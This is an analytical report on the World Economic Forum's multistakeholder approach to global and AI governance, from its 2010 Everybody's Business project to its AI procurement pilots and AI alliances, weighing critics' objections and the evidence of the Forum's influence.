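# The World Economic Forum's Multistakeholder Approach to AI Governance

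## What did the Forum propose for global governance in 2010?

The World Economic Forum (the Forum) is a Swiss foundation that brings together company executives, politicians, officials, academics and civil society leaders, most visibly at its annual meeting in Davos. Since 2017 it has also worked on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), the laws, standards and company practices that shape how people build and use the technology. Its Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution tests draft policies with governments, and its AI alliances include the companies whose products such policies concern. This work reflects the Forum's general view that governments, companies and civil society should tackle global problems together without waiting for treaties. The Forum's *Everybody's Business* (2010), the 600-page report of a project on reforming international institutions, states that view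 most fully.

Klaus Schwab founded the World Economic Forum in 1971 and led it for more than five decades. The *Annual Report 2025–2026* (2026) describes the Forum as an independent, not-for-profit foundation based in Geneva. Laurence Fink of the asset manager BlackRock and André Hoffmann of the drug company Roche co-chair its board of trustees, and Alois Zwinggi, who succeeded Børge Brende, is its president and chief executive. The Forum's members are large companies, which also provide most of its money, whereas the members of an intergovernmental body such as the United Nations are states, which take its formal decisions. In the report's preface, Zwinggi put the number of partners at a record 973, up 5 per cent in a year.

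### Stakeholders in a company and in the world

A stakeholder is a person or body that affects a decision or is affected by it. Schwab built a theory of management on this idea in 1971. *Multi-stakeholder Governance* (Gleckman, 2016) quotes its central sentence: "management of the modern enterprise must serve all stakeholders", acting as their trustee, with the company's long-term growth and prosperity as the goal. Schwab's diagram puts the company in the middle, surrounded by shareholders, creditors, customers, suppliers, collaborators, the national economy, and "government and society" as a single item. Managers have duties to all these groups, but as trustees they decide on the groups' behalf and do not owe them a vote. A rival school holds that managers answer only to shareholders.

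Four decades later, the Forum applied the idea to world politics. *Everybody's Business* calls for a "new stakeholder paradigm of international governance" and explicitly draws the parallel with Schwab's theory of the company. It starts from the UN Charter of 1945, which treats people, or society at large, as the ultimate beneficiaries of international governance, even though states are the main actors. Companies and civil society groups have since gained influence over how global problems turn out. The paper argues that they should therefore feel some ownership of the international system's health, and that the system should give them a role in it.

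The parallel is loose in an important way, because the international system has no equivalent of a company's managers or of the owners who can dismiss them. The theory of the company therefore cannot determine who decides when the world's stakeholders disagree.

"Multistakeholder" can refer to two different arrangements, and much of the later argument depends on which one is meant. In multistakeholder consultation, governments hear from companies, civil society and experts, then make the decisions themselves. The 1992 Earth Summit in Rio worked this way. Gleckman recounts that its action plan recognised nine kinds of non-state group, which could officially take part in the process while states kept the decisions. In multistakeholder governance, companies, civil society and governments set or carry out policy together, without reserving the final decision for governments. Gleckman's examples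 include the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria.

Gleckman acknowledges that the Forest Stewardship Council changed a significant part of the timber market and that the Global Fund raised a great deal of new money for health. But he thinks the Global Fund also weakened the standing of the World Health Organization, and the Fund's own results don't reflect that harm.

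### How the Global Redesign Initiative worked

The Forum launched its Global Redesign Initiative at the start of 2009. Richard Samans, a managing director at the Forum, led the project with Mark Malloch-Brown, a former deputy secretary-general of the UN. In *Q&A*, a November 2010 interview with Rajiv Shirali for the Indian newspaper *Business Standard*, Samans said the Forum started the project because the financial crisis had exposed how badly existing institutions coped with a shock of that size.

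Most of what outsiders know about how the Global Redesign Initiative worked comes from *Generating New Ideas for Global Governance*, a 2011 account by Matthias Catón, who belonged to its core team of about six people. The team took its ideas mainly from the Global Agenda Councils, standing groups of fifteen to twenty academics, executives, officials and civil society figures that the Forum had set up in 2008. The councils had just finished their first year and, Catón admits, had lacked a specific task. The team let them choose their topics but asked that each proposal address a problem of global cooperation, set out concrete action, and command reasonable consensus within the group that wrote it.

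Because many proposals would concern the work of governments, the Forum wanted governments to endorse the process. It invited Qatar, Singapore and Switzerland to act as patrons, and Tanzania joined later. The team had looked for countries that were too small to be great powers but were respected in international affairs. The first three hosted hearings for local and regional experts, on topics chosen to suit the host: energy security in Doha, Asia's role in global governance in Singapore, and international institutions in Geneva.

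Twenty proposals were tested on participants at Davos in January 2010, in 75-minute sessions with five short talks and a group discussion each. Sixteen rapporteurs then wrote chapters to tie the proposals together under nine themes. Schwab, Malloch-Brown and Samans wrote the introduction, which sets out the general argument. The Forum presented the result to 450 participants from 60 countries at a summit in Doha that May.

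The report contains 58 proposals. Sources differ on how many people were involved. Catón says roughly 1,500 contributed "in one way or another", while Gleckman counts 40 councils and 700 participants. An article published by IISD, a research institute on sustainable development, gives figures of more than 60 task forces and 750 experts. Catón wrote in 2011 that the whole network had more than 70 councils.

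These figures all measure activity, and it is much harder to find out what governments did with the proposals. Samans reported positive feedback in Doha on "a significant number" of them, and said that some suited the agenda of the G20 and others the coming climate conference in Mexico. After the summit, Catón's team spent about a year taking selected proposals to officials, including staff of the OECD, the World Trade Organization and the Asian Development Bank, and logged each contact in an internal database. In his section on the outcome, Catón describes "a rich, very broad pool of ideas" but names no proposal that a government or international organisation had adopted by the time the project ended in mid-2011. Ideas can take years to spread, so that was early to judge, but there is very little evidence that the project influenced policy.

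### The argument of *Everybody's Business*

Schwab, Malloch-Brown and Samans find that the system of states fails in scale, information and coherence. Climate policy, a field in which the Forum was already active, illustrates all three. Scale is a problem when the investment needed to change the world's energy systems far exceeds public budgets. Information is lacking when investors and regulators have no common measure of a company's emissions. Coherence is lacking when environment ministers negotiate targets without the finance and energy ministers, who control most of the means to meet them.

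Based on this diagnosis, the Forum proposed a programme of five steps. The first is for governments to redefine the international system as a wider system of cooperation in which their own treaties and organisations are "a core, but not the sole and sometimes not the most crucial, component". The Forum also proposed strengthening state-based institutions where their rules or capacities are inadequate, which critics tend to give little attention.

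Much of the rest concerns the role of companies and civil society. The three men observe that public-private partnerships had multiplied during the preceding decade, but that their role remained "incremental, even experimental". They want it to become systematic, which would require policy-making processes and institutions to adapt, and some might have to be "fundamentally repositioned". For years it had been possible to consult companies by inviting them to speak at the UN. The Forum proposes to go further and build their participation into how the world makes and carries out policy.

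Four building blocks make up the enlarged system:

- **Political commitments** are public pledges by governments. Leaders can make them fast, and can also forget them.
- **Multilateral law** means treaties and the organisations that rest on them. It binds, but it needs wide consent and so moves slowly.
- **Coalitions of the willing and able** are limited groups of states, often joined by companies and others, that act without universal agreement.
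- **Information metrics** are shared measurements and reporting standards, which let investors, officials and voters compare performance and press the laggards.

The case for using all four is that each has a weakness another can offset. If a treaty stalls, a coalition can start work. Publishing comparable figures on who has kept a pledge gives it some force even when no court will enforce it.

### How the blocks fit together: climate policy

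*Everybody's Business* uses climate as one of its examples and takes up ideas from *Task Force on Low-Carbon Prosperity* (2009), a plan the Forum had published a few months earlier. Gordon Brown, then the British prime minister, had asked the Forum for a "business-led mission" ahead of the UN climate conference in Copenhagen in December 2009. More than 80 companies, together worth nearly a fifth of the market value of all listed corporations, responded. They worked with people from about 40 universities, non-governmental organisations, international agencies and governments.

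The task force called a new UN treaty essential but thought it would not be enough, because national policies were unlikely to shift private investment sufficiently within the ten to fifteen years available. So it proposed adding a "bottom-up" layer of public-private schemes beneath the "top-down" national targets. These were to include up to 25 demonstration plants for capturing and storing carbon dioxide, ten large smart-grid projects, and regional infrastructure funds that could each raise up to $75 billion every three years. The task force also wanted the International Accounting Standards Board to help develop a standard for how companies report on climate.

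The blocks connect most clearly in the plan for carbon capture. Willing governments and companies would share the cost of the first plants and learn from them which methods work. Governments could then consider writing the technology into the successor to the Kyoto Protocol, for instance by letting stored carbon earn credits under the protocol's trading scheme. The coalition's findings would thus make a later treaty easier to agree. The reporting standard would develop in a similar way, with accountants and companies drafting it first and regulators adopting it afterwards. The schemes would also support the rich countries' political commitment to provide money for poorer ones, since public funds would attract additional private capital.

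The task force also wrote that if the negotiations remained unresolved at the end of the year, the schemes would serve as "an insurance policy" and keep up political momentum. The Copenhagen conference ended without a binding treaty, so the negotiations were still unresolved when the Forum presented *Everybody's Business*.

How well such coalitions can make up for a stalled treaty probably depends on why it stalled. They can get around a dispute over procedure or wording more easily than one over money. The task force cites a McKinsey Global Institute estimate that savings in energy use could cut emissions by 6.5 to 8 billion tonnes at an average return of 17 per cent, so companies have reason to join a coalition on energy savings with or without a treaty. Carbon capture, by contrast, adds cost to a power plant and earns nothing back without a carbon price or a subsidy. A coalition on carbon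 capture therefore has to settle who pays, the same question that tends to block climate treaties, and the task force's answer relies heavily on governments and development banks.

### Gleckman's objection

Gleckman worked at the UN Centre on Transnational Corporations before turning to research at the University of Massachusetts Boston, where he wrote a reader's guide to the Forum's report. His essay, published by the Transnational Institute, a research group critical of corporate power, describes the Forum's model as "a partial replacement for intergovernmental decision-making". He is most troubled that this replacement requires no treaty change or vote by a UN body. Companies, willing states, civil society groups and parts of the UN can agree among themselves to handle a problem. The official system may then defer to them, recognise them in practice, or give their work legal standing.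 An earlier commentary from the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York, made the same complaint about the Forum's plan to partly replace decisions by UN governing bodies with voluntary commitments.

Gleckman also objects that the model puts the company at its centre. He bases this on Schwab's 1971 diagram, in which most stakeholders have commercial ties to the firm, everyone else shares a single oval for government and society, and democracy does not appear. He adds that whoever convenes a group chooses its members and frames its problem, and may frame the problem so narrowly that a market solution looks best from the outset. The Forum's secretariat chose the members of the Global Agenda Councils and did not publish the councils' agendas. Gleckman uses such points to draw up eight questions about how these groups select members, spend money and make decisions.

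A case study printed with Gleckman's essay is meant to show the replacement happening. In it, Flavio Valente, a former head of the right-to-food organisation FIAN International, describes Scaling Up Nutrition, an initiative with 123 businesses among its members. By his account, it grew powerful after the World Bank, UNICEF and rich governments undermined and then left the UN's Standing Committee on Nutrition. If he is right, the danger Gleckman describes is real, but the case is poor evidence of the Forum's influence. Valente traces the initiative to an idea at the World Bank, backed by the Gates Foundation and promoted by officials around the UN secretary-general. These sponsors were powerful and had little need of the Forum's report.

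### How far the text bears the objection out

"Replacement" is too strong a word for what Schwab, Malloch-Brown and Samans say they want. They call intergovernmental institutions a core of the system and propose to strengthen them. The climate plan is consistent with this, since it presents its public-private schemes as a complement to a treaty. It also asks the parties to the UN climate convention to create the schemes themselves, by a decision in Copenhagen, so a government that disliked them could have objected in the usual way.

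But Gleckman wrote "partial", and in the rest of the quotation about the core, intergovernmental institutions are "sometimes not the most crucial" component. Somebody has to judge when that is so. Governments would have done this under the climate plan, but a coalition that doesn't need universal agreement can also judge for itself and settle the matter without the states outside it. Many of those states will be small or poor. Each has a vote equal to that of the United States in the UN General Assembly, but may not have a seat in a group formed by invitation. This part of the objection holds regardless of intent, because it follows from allowing a coalition to proceed without the rest.

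Gleckman's version of the charge about the company holds up less well. A diagram of a firm's duties naturally has the firm in the middle, and whoever drew it would not necessarily draw the world that way. *Everybody's Business* names people at large as the ultimate stakeholder. The way the Forum works is better evidence for the charge. Companies are its members and pay most of its costs. Its climate task force called itself business-led and had about twice as many companies as other institutions. This means that companies had more people present when the drafting began than anyone who might have wanted a different draft. It does not prove that any proposal served the companies at public expense, and some proposals, such as compulsory-looking standards for energy use, would have cost certain firms money.

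The Forum's position is weakest on accountability. Participants in a coalition can opt in and out, as Gleckman notes, and nothing obliges them to fund what they have agreed or to answer to the people affected. A treaty identifies who has promised what and usually passes through a parliament, although states also break their promises and many governments at the UN are not accountable to their own citizens. Gleckman lists four possible remedies, without concluding that companies must stay out. They range from a ban on corporate involvement in global policy-making, modelled on the tobacco convention, to an international agreement that would set rules for multistakeholder groups as an adjunct to the work of states. The last of these is compatible with most of what the Forum proposed.

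Climate was in one respect an easy case for the Forum's model, because a UN convention already existed whose parties met every year and could approve or reject a coalition's results. When the Forum took up AI in 2017, there was no AI treaty, and so no parties to do this. A group that drafted rules had no intergovernmental core to complement.

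## How is a pilot meant to change AI policy, and has it done so?

The Global Redesign Initiative ended in 2011. In March 2017, the Forum opened its Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution in San Francisco to work on policy for new technologies, including AI. In April 2019, Richard Samans, who had helped lead the initiative, introduced the Forum's white paper *Globalization 4.0* (2019), which discusses how international cooperation should adapt to such technologies.

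The paper repeats much of the 2010 argument. Samans wants to strengthen the United Nations, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, and to anchor them in "a wider, multidimensional geometry of cooperative arrangements". He recommends a "bottom-up or inductive approach" in which companies, cities and other groups work alongside national governments, because he expects it to be quicker and to earn more public trust. The paper highlights 45 multistakeholder initiatives as promising, and the Forum facilitates or has some other link to 25 of them.

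The claim that the AI pilots descend from the 2010 report is an inference from these shared ideas and from Samans's part in both. In his preface, Samans doesn't mention the initiative, and he states that the paper is not an institutional position of the Forum. One important difference is that Catón's team finished its proposals before looking for officials who might want them, whereas the Centre tries to get a government involved before there is a draft.

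### The four phases

The Centre's theory of change, its account of how an activity is supposed to produce a result, has four phases, each of which depends on an assumption that may not be true.

| Phase | What happens | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping the need | Staff and partners ask officials, companies and researchers where rules are missing | Written guidance can fill the gap, and the real shortage isn't of money, staff or law |
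| Co-design | Officials, companies and others draft a framework together | Companies know things that officials don't, and someone in the room will notice if the draft favours the companies |
| Testing | Governments or companies try the draft on real decisions | Volunteers meet the same problems as everyone else, and the drafters change the text in response |
| Spreading | The Forum publishes the result and national centres adapt it | What suits one government suits others, and they will use it though nobody obliges them to |

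No phase needs a treaty or a vote, but a participating government still decides whether to use the text. Gleckman's complaint about replacing intergovernmental decisions is therefore weaker against a pilot than against a coalition that acts on its own. A pilot falls somewhere between the two meanings of "multistakeholder", because companies help write the policy and a government makes the final decision on its own version.

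### Writing guidelines for buying AI

In November 2018, the Forum began a project called "Unlocking Public Sector AI", whose main product was a set of guidelines for how governments buy AI. The project's toolkit, *AI Procurement in a Box* (2020), says that governments want AI but have little experience of buying it, and that they cannot use opaque algorithms as freely as private firms can. The Forum also expects the guidelines to influence more than the offices that follow them, because a large customer's demands can set the standard in a young market. This would be regulation by soft law, meaning guidelines that no court enforces. Suppliers could also benefit, since clear guidelines might overcome officials' reluctance to buy and "open new markets for companies".

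Drafting took ten months. Global Government Forum's *UK government to test AI procurement guidelines* lists the co-designers as the Forum's AI team, the UK government's Office for AI, the consultancy Deloitte, and the software companies Salesforce and Splunk. They consulted academics, civil society and procurement specialists. The toolkit's workbook has five lead authors: the Forum's project lead, a student fellow, one person on secondment from the Office for AI, another on secondment from Deloitte Canada, and Splunk's director of government affairs for Europe, the Middle East and Africa.

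Splunk also has its own chapter in the workbook, about agencies that add AI to a system they already have "without going through an independent AI procurement process". The advice is useful because many organisations acquire AI this way. Existing suppliers also face the least competition when agencies take this route.

The Forum published ten draft guidelines on 20 September 2019. They tell buyers to describe the problem and let suppliers propose the solution, to assess the risks before inviting bids, to check whether the necessary data exist, and to keep the supplier involved after delivery. The Office for AI issued its own draft, which was much the same in substance but narrower in places and tied to British rules.

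### What changed after testing

The UK was to run the first pilot, which Computer Weekly reported would start that autumn. The Forum's *Pilot: UK* lists the Food Standards Agency and the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy as the teams involved. The workbook also credits the transport department, a defence laboratory, a Home Office unit and some local governments with user testing and piloting.

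The Forum's accounts of when the guidelines were piloted are hard to reconcile. Its press release *More than 20 Governance Protocols Created or Piloted to Accelerate Impact* (January 2020) describes them as "already piloted in the United Kingdom, UAE, and Bahrain". Yet the June 2020 edition refers to pilots "to be held" with the UK, the United Arab Emirates and Colombia. An editor may have missed an old sentence, or a second round may have been coming. Either way, it is unclear how much testing the June text is based on.

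The later edition seems to be a light revision of the draft, at least in the first five headings, two of which are unchanged and three reworded. Under the draft, buyers were to make sure that their request for proposals incorporated legislation and codes of practice. The later edition limits this to "potentially relevant" ones. Sanchez-Graells, a procurement lawyer at the University of Bristol, had objected to that guideline in 2019 in *'Experimental' WEF/UK Guidelines for AI Procurement*. He pointed out that laws bind suppliers whether or not a tender mentions them, and that no buyer can work out every rule that applies to bidders from several countries. The new wording addresses his objection slightly, though buyers must still review the law and refer to it. The change could have come from his comment, from the pilot teams or from neither.

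Overall, he thought most of the draft identified issues but gave officials no guidance on how to resolve them. He liked the advice on data but noted that it assumed buyers already understood their own data, which he believed few did. He advised other governments to "wait and see" before adopting the guidelines.

The British government published its final version, *Guidelines for AI procurement*, on 8 June 2020. It has ten considerations of its own and explains a purchase stage by stage. It is meant for central government departments, but other public bodies "may also follow" it.

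The workbook contains case studies from four governments, and the British one reports the most impressive result. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency oversees 23,000 garages that test whether vehicles are roadworthy. Working with a supplier, it grouped the garages by how they behaved over three months of tests and gave each a risk score. Examiners then needed half as much time to prepare for an enforcement visit. But the agency had not asked for AI, and only learned from the bids that AI could help. It could hardly have been following guidelines on buying AI when it didn't know it was buying AI, so the case illustrates the guidelines but is not evidence that they work.

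Dubai's pilot is better evidence of change. The Dubai Electricity and Water Authority had spent five months choosing a supplier for a chatbot that would fetch performance data for its managers, and thought this too slow. In October 2019 it held a four-day workshop on the guidelines with the Forum and the Dubai Future Foundation. It then formed a committee to check AI tenders against the guidelines, and designed a faster procurement track with the two organisations. The authority did change how it buys, but it is unclear whether it buys better, since the new track includes a list of pre-approved suppliers and one of the ten guidelines is to create a level playing field. Bahrain already had such a list for cloud services, and admitted that it still had to open the list to newer firms.

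### Where the toolkit went next

By May 2022 the toolkit was one of the most widely copied projects in the Centre's network, according to the Forum's *Unpacking AI Procurement in a Box* (2022). Pilots and use cases had taken place in the UK, Bahrain, the United Arab Emirates and India. Colombia, which the toolkit had named as a future test site, was not among them. Brazil added two pilots in 2021 and issued its own guide in March 2022.

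São Paulo's metro wanted a system of cameras and sensors that would predict when its tracks needed repair. The metro used a procurement procedure meant for products that do not yet exist, and set up an independent board of specialists to assess the risks. It also carried out Brazil's first algorithmic impact assessment, a structured review of the harm an automated system might do. The other pilot, at the Hospital das Clínicas, was mostly preparation, because the hospital needed to connect more than 60 separate IT systems before it could make much use of AI.

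The 2022 paper is franker than most of what the Forum publishes about its own projects. It reports that many public bodies lack the data, equipment and staff needed to use the toolkit, and proposes a "phase zero" to address this. Sanchez-Graells had raised the same problem before testing began. The paper also shows that governments build much of their AI themselves, and purchasing guidelines do not affect those tools. US federal agencies developed 84 of their AI tools in-house, 53 per cent of those counted. In Brazil the figure was at least 33 out of 44, and another five came from partnerships with universities and research institutes, so companies sold no more than six. These counts date from 2020, too late to influence the Forum's choice of subject, but they suggest that public purchasing has much less influence on AI than the Forum assumed.

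The Forum conceded that "more evidence is needed" that public purchasing pushes the market towards ethical AI, and it proposed indicators for future pilots. A few would show a change in practice, such as how many of the guidelines a tender applies or whether the contract has a clause on bias. Many others count workshops, presentations and media coverage. None of the indicators compares a system bought under the guidelines with one bought without them.

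In the UK, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Buying AI* (2024) reviewed 16 laws, policy papers and pieces of guidance, including the procurement guidelines. The institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, found that local government had no "clear or comprehensive account" of how to buy AI in the public interest. The documents used 14 different terms related to fairness, sometimes interchangeably. Because the review covered only texts, it does not show whether any department bought better or worse, and the guidelines were mainly for central government. But four years after they were published, councils that wanted help still had to piece it together themselves.

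University of Bristol's *Guaranteeing public sector adoption of trustworthy AI*, written after a government policy paper of March 2023, notes that no UK regulator had the direct task of monitoring how public bodies adopt AI. In *Responsibly Buying Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Sanchez-Graells argues that contracts are the wrong tool for this task because public buyers, who are supposed to set the rules for their suppliers, often rely on industry-written standards and suppliers' self-assessments when buying AI. He would give the task to an independent authority. He is criticizing British policy and may underrate what a well-staffed buyer can do, but the Forum's own findings on skills suggest that few buyers are well staffed.

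### Facial recognition and New Zealand

The Centre has also worked with police bodies on facial recognition and with New Zealand on the regulation of AI. The January 2020 press release mentions both in a single line, as new initiatives. Co-design is harder on these topics than on procurement. Officials who help write purchasing guidelines are mostly placing demands on others, whereas police who help write rules on facial recognition are limiting their own powers and have reason to prefer loose wording. Adopting such rules changes a force's practice only if officers sometimes refrain from a search they would otherwise have made. The New Zealand project was about regulation itself, so evidence of its effect would be a change in the state's rules or in how its regulators work.

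### Counting protocols

The same press release puts the number of governance protocols from the Centre's first three years at "more than 20" in the headline, "up to 20" in a summary line and "almost 20" in the main text. This discrepancy is small, but a bigger problem is that the release counts protocols "created or piloted", so a published document and a regulation in force count equally toward the total.

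Most of the AI items on the list are documents. One is a toolkit for company boards, which more than 100 companies had commented on. Another is a voluntary framework and self-assessment checklist for companies, produced with the government of Singapore. The strongest item is a drone policy in force. Rwanda had spent a year applying a new approach to drone regulation that the network had helped to design, and the Forum credits this approach with a 200-fold expansion of a national drone delivery programme. However, the release doesn't explain the figure or discuss how much the programme would have grown under the old rules.

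The most recent account is *The Fourth Industrial Revolution Network 2024–2025 Impact Report* (2026), which covers September 2024 to December 2025. Each case study has a "Result" section, and the results vary widely. One is a "100% endorsement rate" for a Saudi centre's framework on space debris, from a process with 52 participants. This is presented as showing that global consensus is possible. Saudi Arabia's pilot of a Forum blueprint for quantum technology led to another publication.

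Serbia's centre has achieved more. After consulting more than 500 people and organisations, it coordinated a law and a digital system that replaced paper forms for sick leave. The report estimates that this saves employers 750 million to 1.8 billion dinars a year, or roughly $7.5 million to $18 million. That range is wide, but people in Serbia will notice if they no longer have to carry forms around while ill. However, this is a reform of public administration and has little to do with governing AI. None of the achievements highlighted in the executive summary is a trial of rules for AI.

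The network's hosts have also changed. In 2020 the Forum described its affiliate centres as "operated by host governments". Of the five centres launched in January 2026, only the one for energy and cyber resilience in Andhra Pradesh has a government as its named host. Imperial College London hosts a centre for AI-driven innovation, and the technology event VivaTech hosts a European AI centre in Paris. Abu Dhabi has two, one at a research institute and one at an AI university. The AI centres' stated aims are mostly adoption, innovation and competitiveness. A centre without a government host can still draft rules, but it has no ministry of its own to try them out. Brazil's centre, which ran the two procurement pilots, does not appear on the report's map of the network.

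### Did the Forum cause the changes?

A government that pilots a text and then adopts it might have done much the same without the Forum. Pilots are voluntary, and governments that volunteer to test AI guidelines are probably already working on the subject. The UK had an Office for AI, a framework on data ethics and a guide to using AI in the public sector before the draft guidelines appeared, and one of its officials then helped to write the Forum's toolkit. When such a government adopts the result, it may have influenced the Forum at least as much as the Forum influenced it.

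Governments also get the same ideas from several sources. Both the toolkit and the British guidelines refer readers to Canada's directive on automated decision-making, which already sorted systems by their likely impact. A ministry that now assesses an algorithm before buying it could have learned to do so directly from Canada. São Paulo's metro carried out such an assessment in a Forum pilot, but Brazil's national AI strategy had also recommended them.

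The Forum's influence is easiest to trace in the origin of a document. The British guidelines state that they "were initiated through" its project, and a government has little reason to claim this falsely. To learn whether the guidelines affected actual purchases, a researcher would have to compare tenders from before and after June 2020, in departments that used the guidelines and in similar ones that did not, and look for the data checks, bias clauses and audit plans that the guidelines recommend. Governments publish many of their tenders, so a researcher could start without the Forum's help.

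## What do the Forum's AI alliances do, and what does industry gain?

The Forum's AI alliances have standing members (companies, officials, academics and civil society groups) who meet in working groups and help write reports and frameworks for general use, whereas a pilot tries out a single draft policy. Nobody has to test a framework before the Forum publishes it, or report afterwards on whether they applied it. This makes it hard to find out what difference an alliance has made, even though its publications are easy to find.

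### From a council to an alliance

In 2019 the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution set up six councils on new technologies, including the Global AI Council. The councils were to advise the Centre on its pilots, according to the Forum's announcement, which The Blockchain reposted. The AI council's co-chairs were Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, and Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who had run Google China, according to VentureBeat's *World Economic Forum launches Global AI Council to address governance gaps*. Its members included IBM, the engineers' association IEEE and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, as well as ministers from the United Kingdom, Colombia and the United Arab Emirates. A year later the Forum was planning procurement pilots with the same three governments.

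The Global AI Action Alliance followed in January 2021, with more than 100 members. It aimed to "speed the adoption of inclusive, trusted, and transparent AI", according to the Forum's *Media Fact Sheet and FAQ Global AI Action Alliance* (2021). Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive, co-chaired the steering committee with Vilas Dhar of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a charity that funds work on AI and data. The committee also included the OECD, UNESCO and the head of the International Trade Union Confederation. The McGovern Foundation funded the alliance with a $500,000 grant, VentureBeat reported in *World Economic Forum launches global alliance to speed adoption of trustworthy AI*.

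In an announcement accompanying the fact sheet, IBM offered participants its own AI ethics methods and the "consulting expertise" to put them into practice. Krishna openly explained why a technology company would want such an alliance. In Devex's *New alliance aims to draw unheard voices into ethical AI conversation*, he said AI could unlock $14 trillion in economic value by 2035 and added that "the inhibitor is trust."

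On 15 June 2023 the Forum launched the AI Governance Alliance, which focused on generative AI. It grew out of a summit that April and the summit's 30 guidelines, the Presidio Recommendations. The four outside statements in the launch announcement came from executives of Microsoft, Google, Meta and IBM.

### Three workstreams and their knowledge partners

The new alliance had three workstreams: Safe Systems and Technologies, Responsible Applications and Transformation, and Resilient Governance and Regulation. Each produced a briefing paper for Davos in January 2024. Cathy Li, who heads the Forum's AI work, summarised them in *AI Governance Alliance unveils inaugural report on equitable AI strategies* (2024). The safety paper proposed that everyone involved in a model's life cycle share responsibility for its risks and look for them early. The applications paper advised companies to evaluate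 each use of generative AI separately. The governance paper compared national approaches and called for international coordination.

IBM Consulting worked on the first two papers and Accenture, another consultancy, on the third. In the Forum's *AI Governance Alliance Calls for Inclusive Access to Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), IBM's vice-chairman called the company the "knowledge partner" for the series, which in practice means that it helps to produce the reports. The Technical University of Munich, where one member of the alliance teaches, describes the alliance as "led together with IBM and Accenture" in *Prof. Gasser is part of the World Economic Forum's AI Governance Alliance*, while the Forum itself writes only of collaboration.

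The Forum invited businesses, academics and regulators to contribute when it launched the alliance. Its *AI Global Alliance* now invites organisations to enquire about partnering, but does not state a fee, the criteria for admission or who decides.

The Forum also gives inconsistent figures for the alliance's size. In January 2024, its *AI Governance Alliance* counted more than 250 members from over 200 organisations. *About the AI Global Alliance* gives "over 603 members from more than 500 organizations", whereas the alliance's front page gives more than 1,200 individual members and over 600 organisations. One of these pages may be out of date, or they may count members differently. None of the three sources breaks the membership down by sector, so it is unclear whether companies are a majority.

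### A new name and four more workstreams

The Forum renamed the body the AI Global Alliance around the turn of 2026. The Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2025), published on 27 November, still used the old name, while its *Rethinking AI Sovereignty* (2026), dated 20 January, used the new one. The Forum doesn't explain the change on the alliance's own pages, where it applies the new name back to the 2023 launch. The technology section of its 2025–2026 annual report doesn't mention the alliance.

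The alliance's work had begun to move beyond governance before the Forum dropped "Governance" from its name. The Forum's *Annual Report 2024–2025*, which uses the old name, already describes the alliance's workstreams as supporting industrial sectors and "enabling their innovation". The old and new versions of Li's official biography use different names for the alliance but give it the same purpose, preparing countries and societies for an age of AI.

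The change in the workstreams is easier to follow. There are now seven:

- **Resilient AI Governance and Regulation** continues one of the original three under nearly the same title.
- **Frontier AI Systems and Capabilities** is the closest successor to the safety workstream. It brings together chief science officers and AI developers to agree on technical standards and safety protocols, according to the Forum's page on the track.
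- **AI Transformation of Industries** and **AI-First Enterprises** are about how companies use AI and reorganise around it.
- **MINDS** is a recognition programme for successful uses of AI.
- **AI Competitiveness through Regional Collaboration** advises countries on building up their AI economies.
- **AI and Energy** covers both AI's demand for power and its use in saving energy.

The share of workstreams devoted to rules and safeguards has thus fallen from two of three to two of seven. The Forum doesn't publish how many people or how much money each workstream has, so these two may be as active as before.

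### Counting the reports

The alliance's timeline lists 15 reports or report series from January 2024 to June 2026. The table sorts them by main subject, based on their descriptions in the Forum's *Our Reports*.

| Year | Rules and safeguards | Adoption and competitiveness |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Three briefing papers (one series); governance of generative AI | Primer on AI agents |
| 2025 | Responsible AI playbook; evaluation and governance of agents | AI in individual industries (one series); regional competitiveness; AI and energy |
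| 2026, to June | Authorisation of agents | Lessons from MINDS; investment and AI sovereignty; reorganising companies; infrastructure and sovereignty; Asia's AI opportunity; the AI-first company |
| Total | 5 | 10 |

The alliance still writes about safeguards, but since the start of 2025 it has written much more about adoption. The totals are rough. Digitalisation World's *Advancing AI transformation* puts the industry series at nine reports, and counting every paper in both series separately gives 6 on safeguards and 19 on adoption. Some titles could also fit either category. If the energy report and the primer on agents counted as safeguards, adoption would lead by only eight to seven. A count of titles also doesn't reflect each report's length, quality or readership.

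The Forum would probably object to this division. In March 2026 it wrote that AI governance "is becoming a competitiveness strategy", because governments see common standards as a way to promote growth. This is partly right, since customers are more likely to buy a system they trust. But a report on redesigning a company around AI doesn't restrain anyone, however much growth it brings. The Action Alliance of 2021 also aimed to speed adoption, so the Forum may have returned to an older goal after a period when it put governance first because of generative AI.

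Even the reports on safeguards are mostly written for companies that deploy AI. *AI Agents in Action*, which the Forum wrote with the consultancy Capgemini, is "tailored mainly for adopters". It compares AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, to new employees. It advises companies to classify an agent first by its role, autonomy, authority, predictability and setting. They should then test it on cases with known answers, run it with a human checking its work, and give it more freedom only as it proves reliable. At every stage, the agent should have access only to what its task requires.

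This is sensible advice, and a second volume, published in May 2026, turns it into a document that sets out what each agent may do. The company that uses the agent writes and enforces this document, with no role for regulators, courts, or people outside the company whom the agent might harm.

### What companies get out of it

Consultancies have the most visible role. Of the 15 entries on the timeline, the Forum describes 14 as joint work with at least one consulting firm. Accenture worked on seven, Capgemini on three, Bain on two, and KPMG and Kearney on one each. IBM Consulting worked with Accenture on the briefing papers. These firms earn money by helping clients adopt AI and comply with rules about it, and a report under the Forum's name is good publicity for both services. Capgemini's *AI safe systems and technologies* lists the reports on agents among the firm's "key publications".

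MINDS offers companies publicity more directly. According to the Forum's *About the MINDS Programme*, winners get exposure through the Forum's media channels and events, the chance to present their work, and access to other executives. A technology supplier must apply with a client, so a successful application also advertises the supplier's product. Accenture helps run the programme and co-wrote the report on its lessons.

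The first three cohorts contained 18, 15 and 16 cases. Companies are adopting AI faster than evidence of its benefits is coming in, and the Forum presents the cases as an answer to that problem. But they can't show how often such projects succeed, because failed projects don't apply. The Forum selects cases for measurable results in use, so being selected doesn't show that a project followed the alliance's advice on safeguards.

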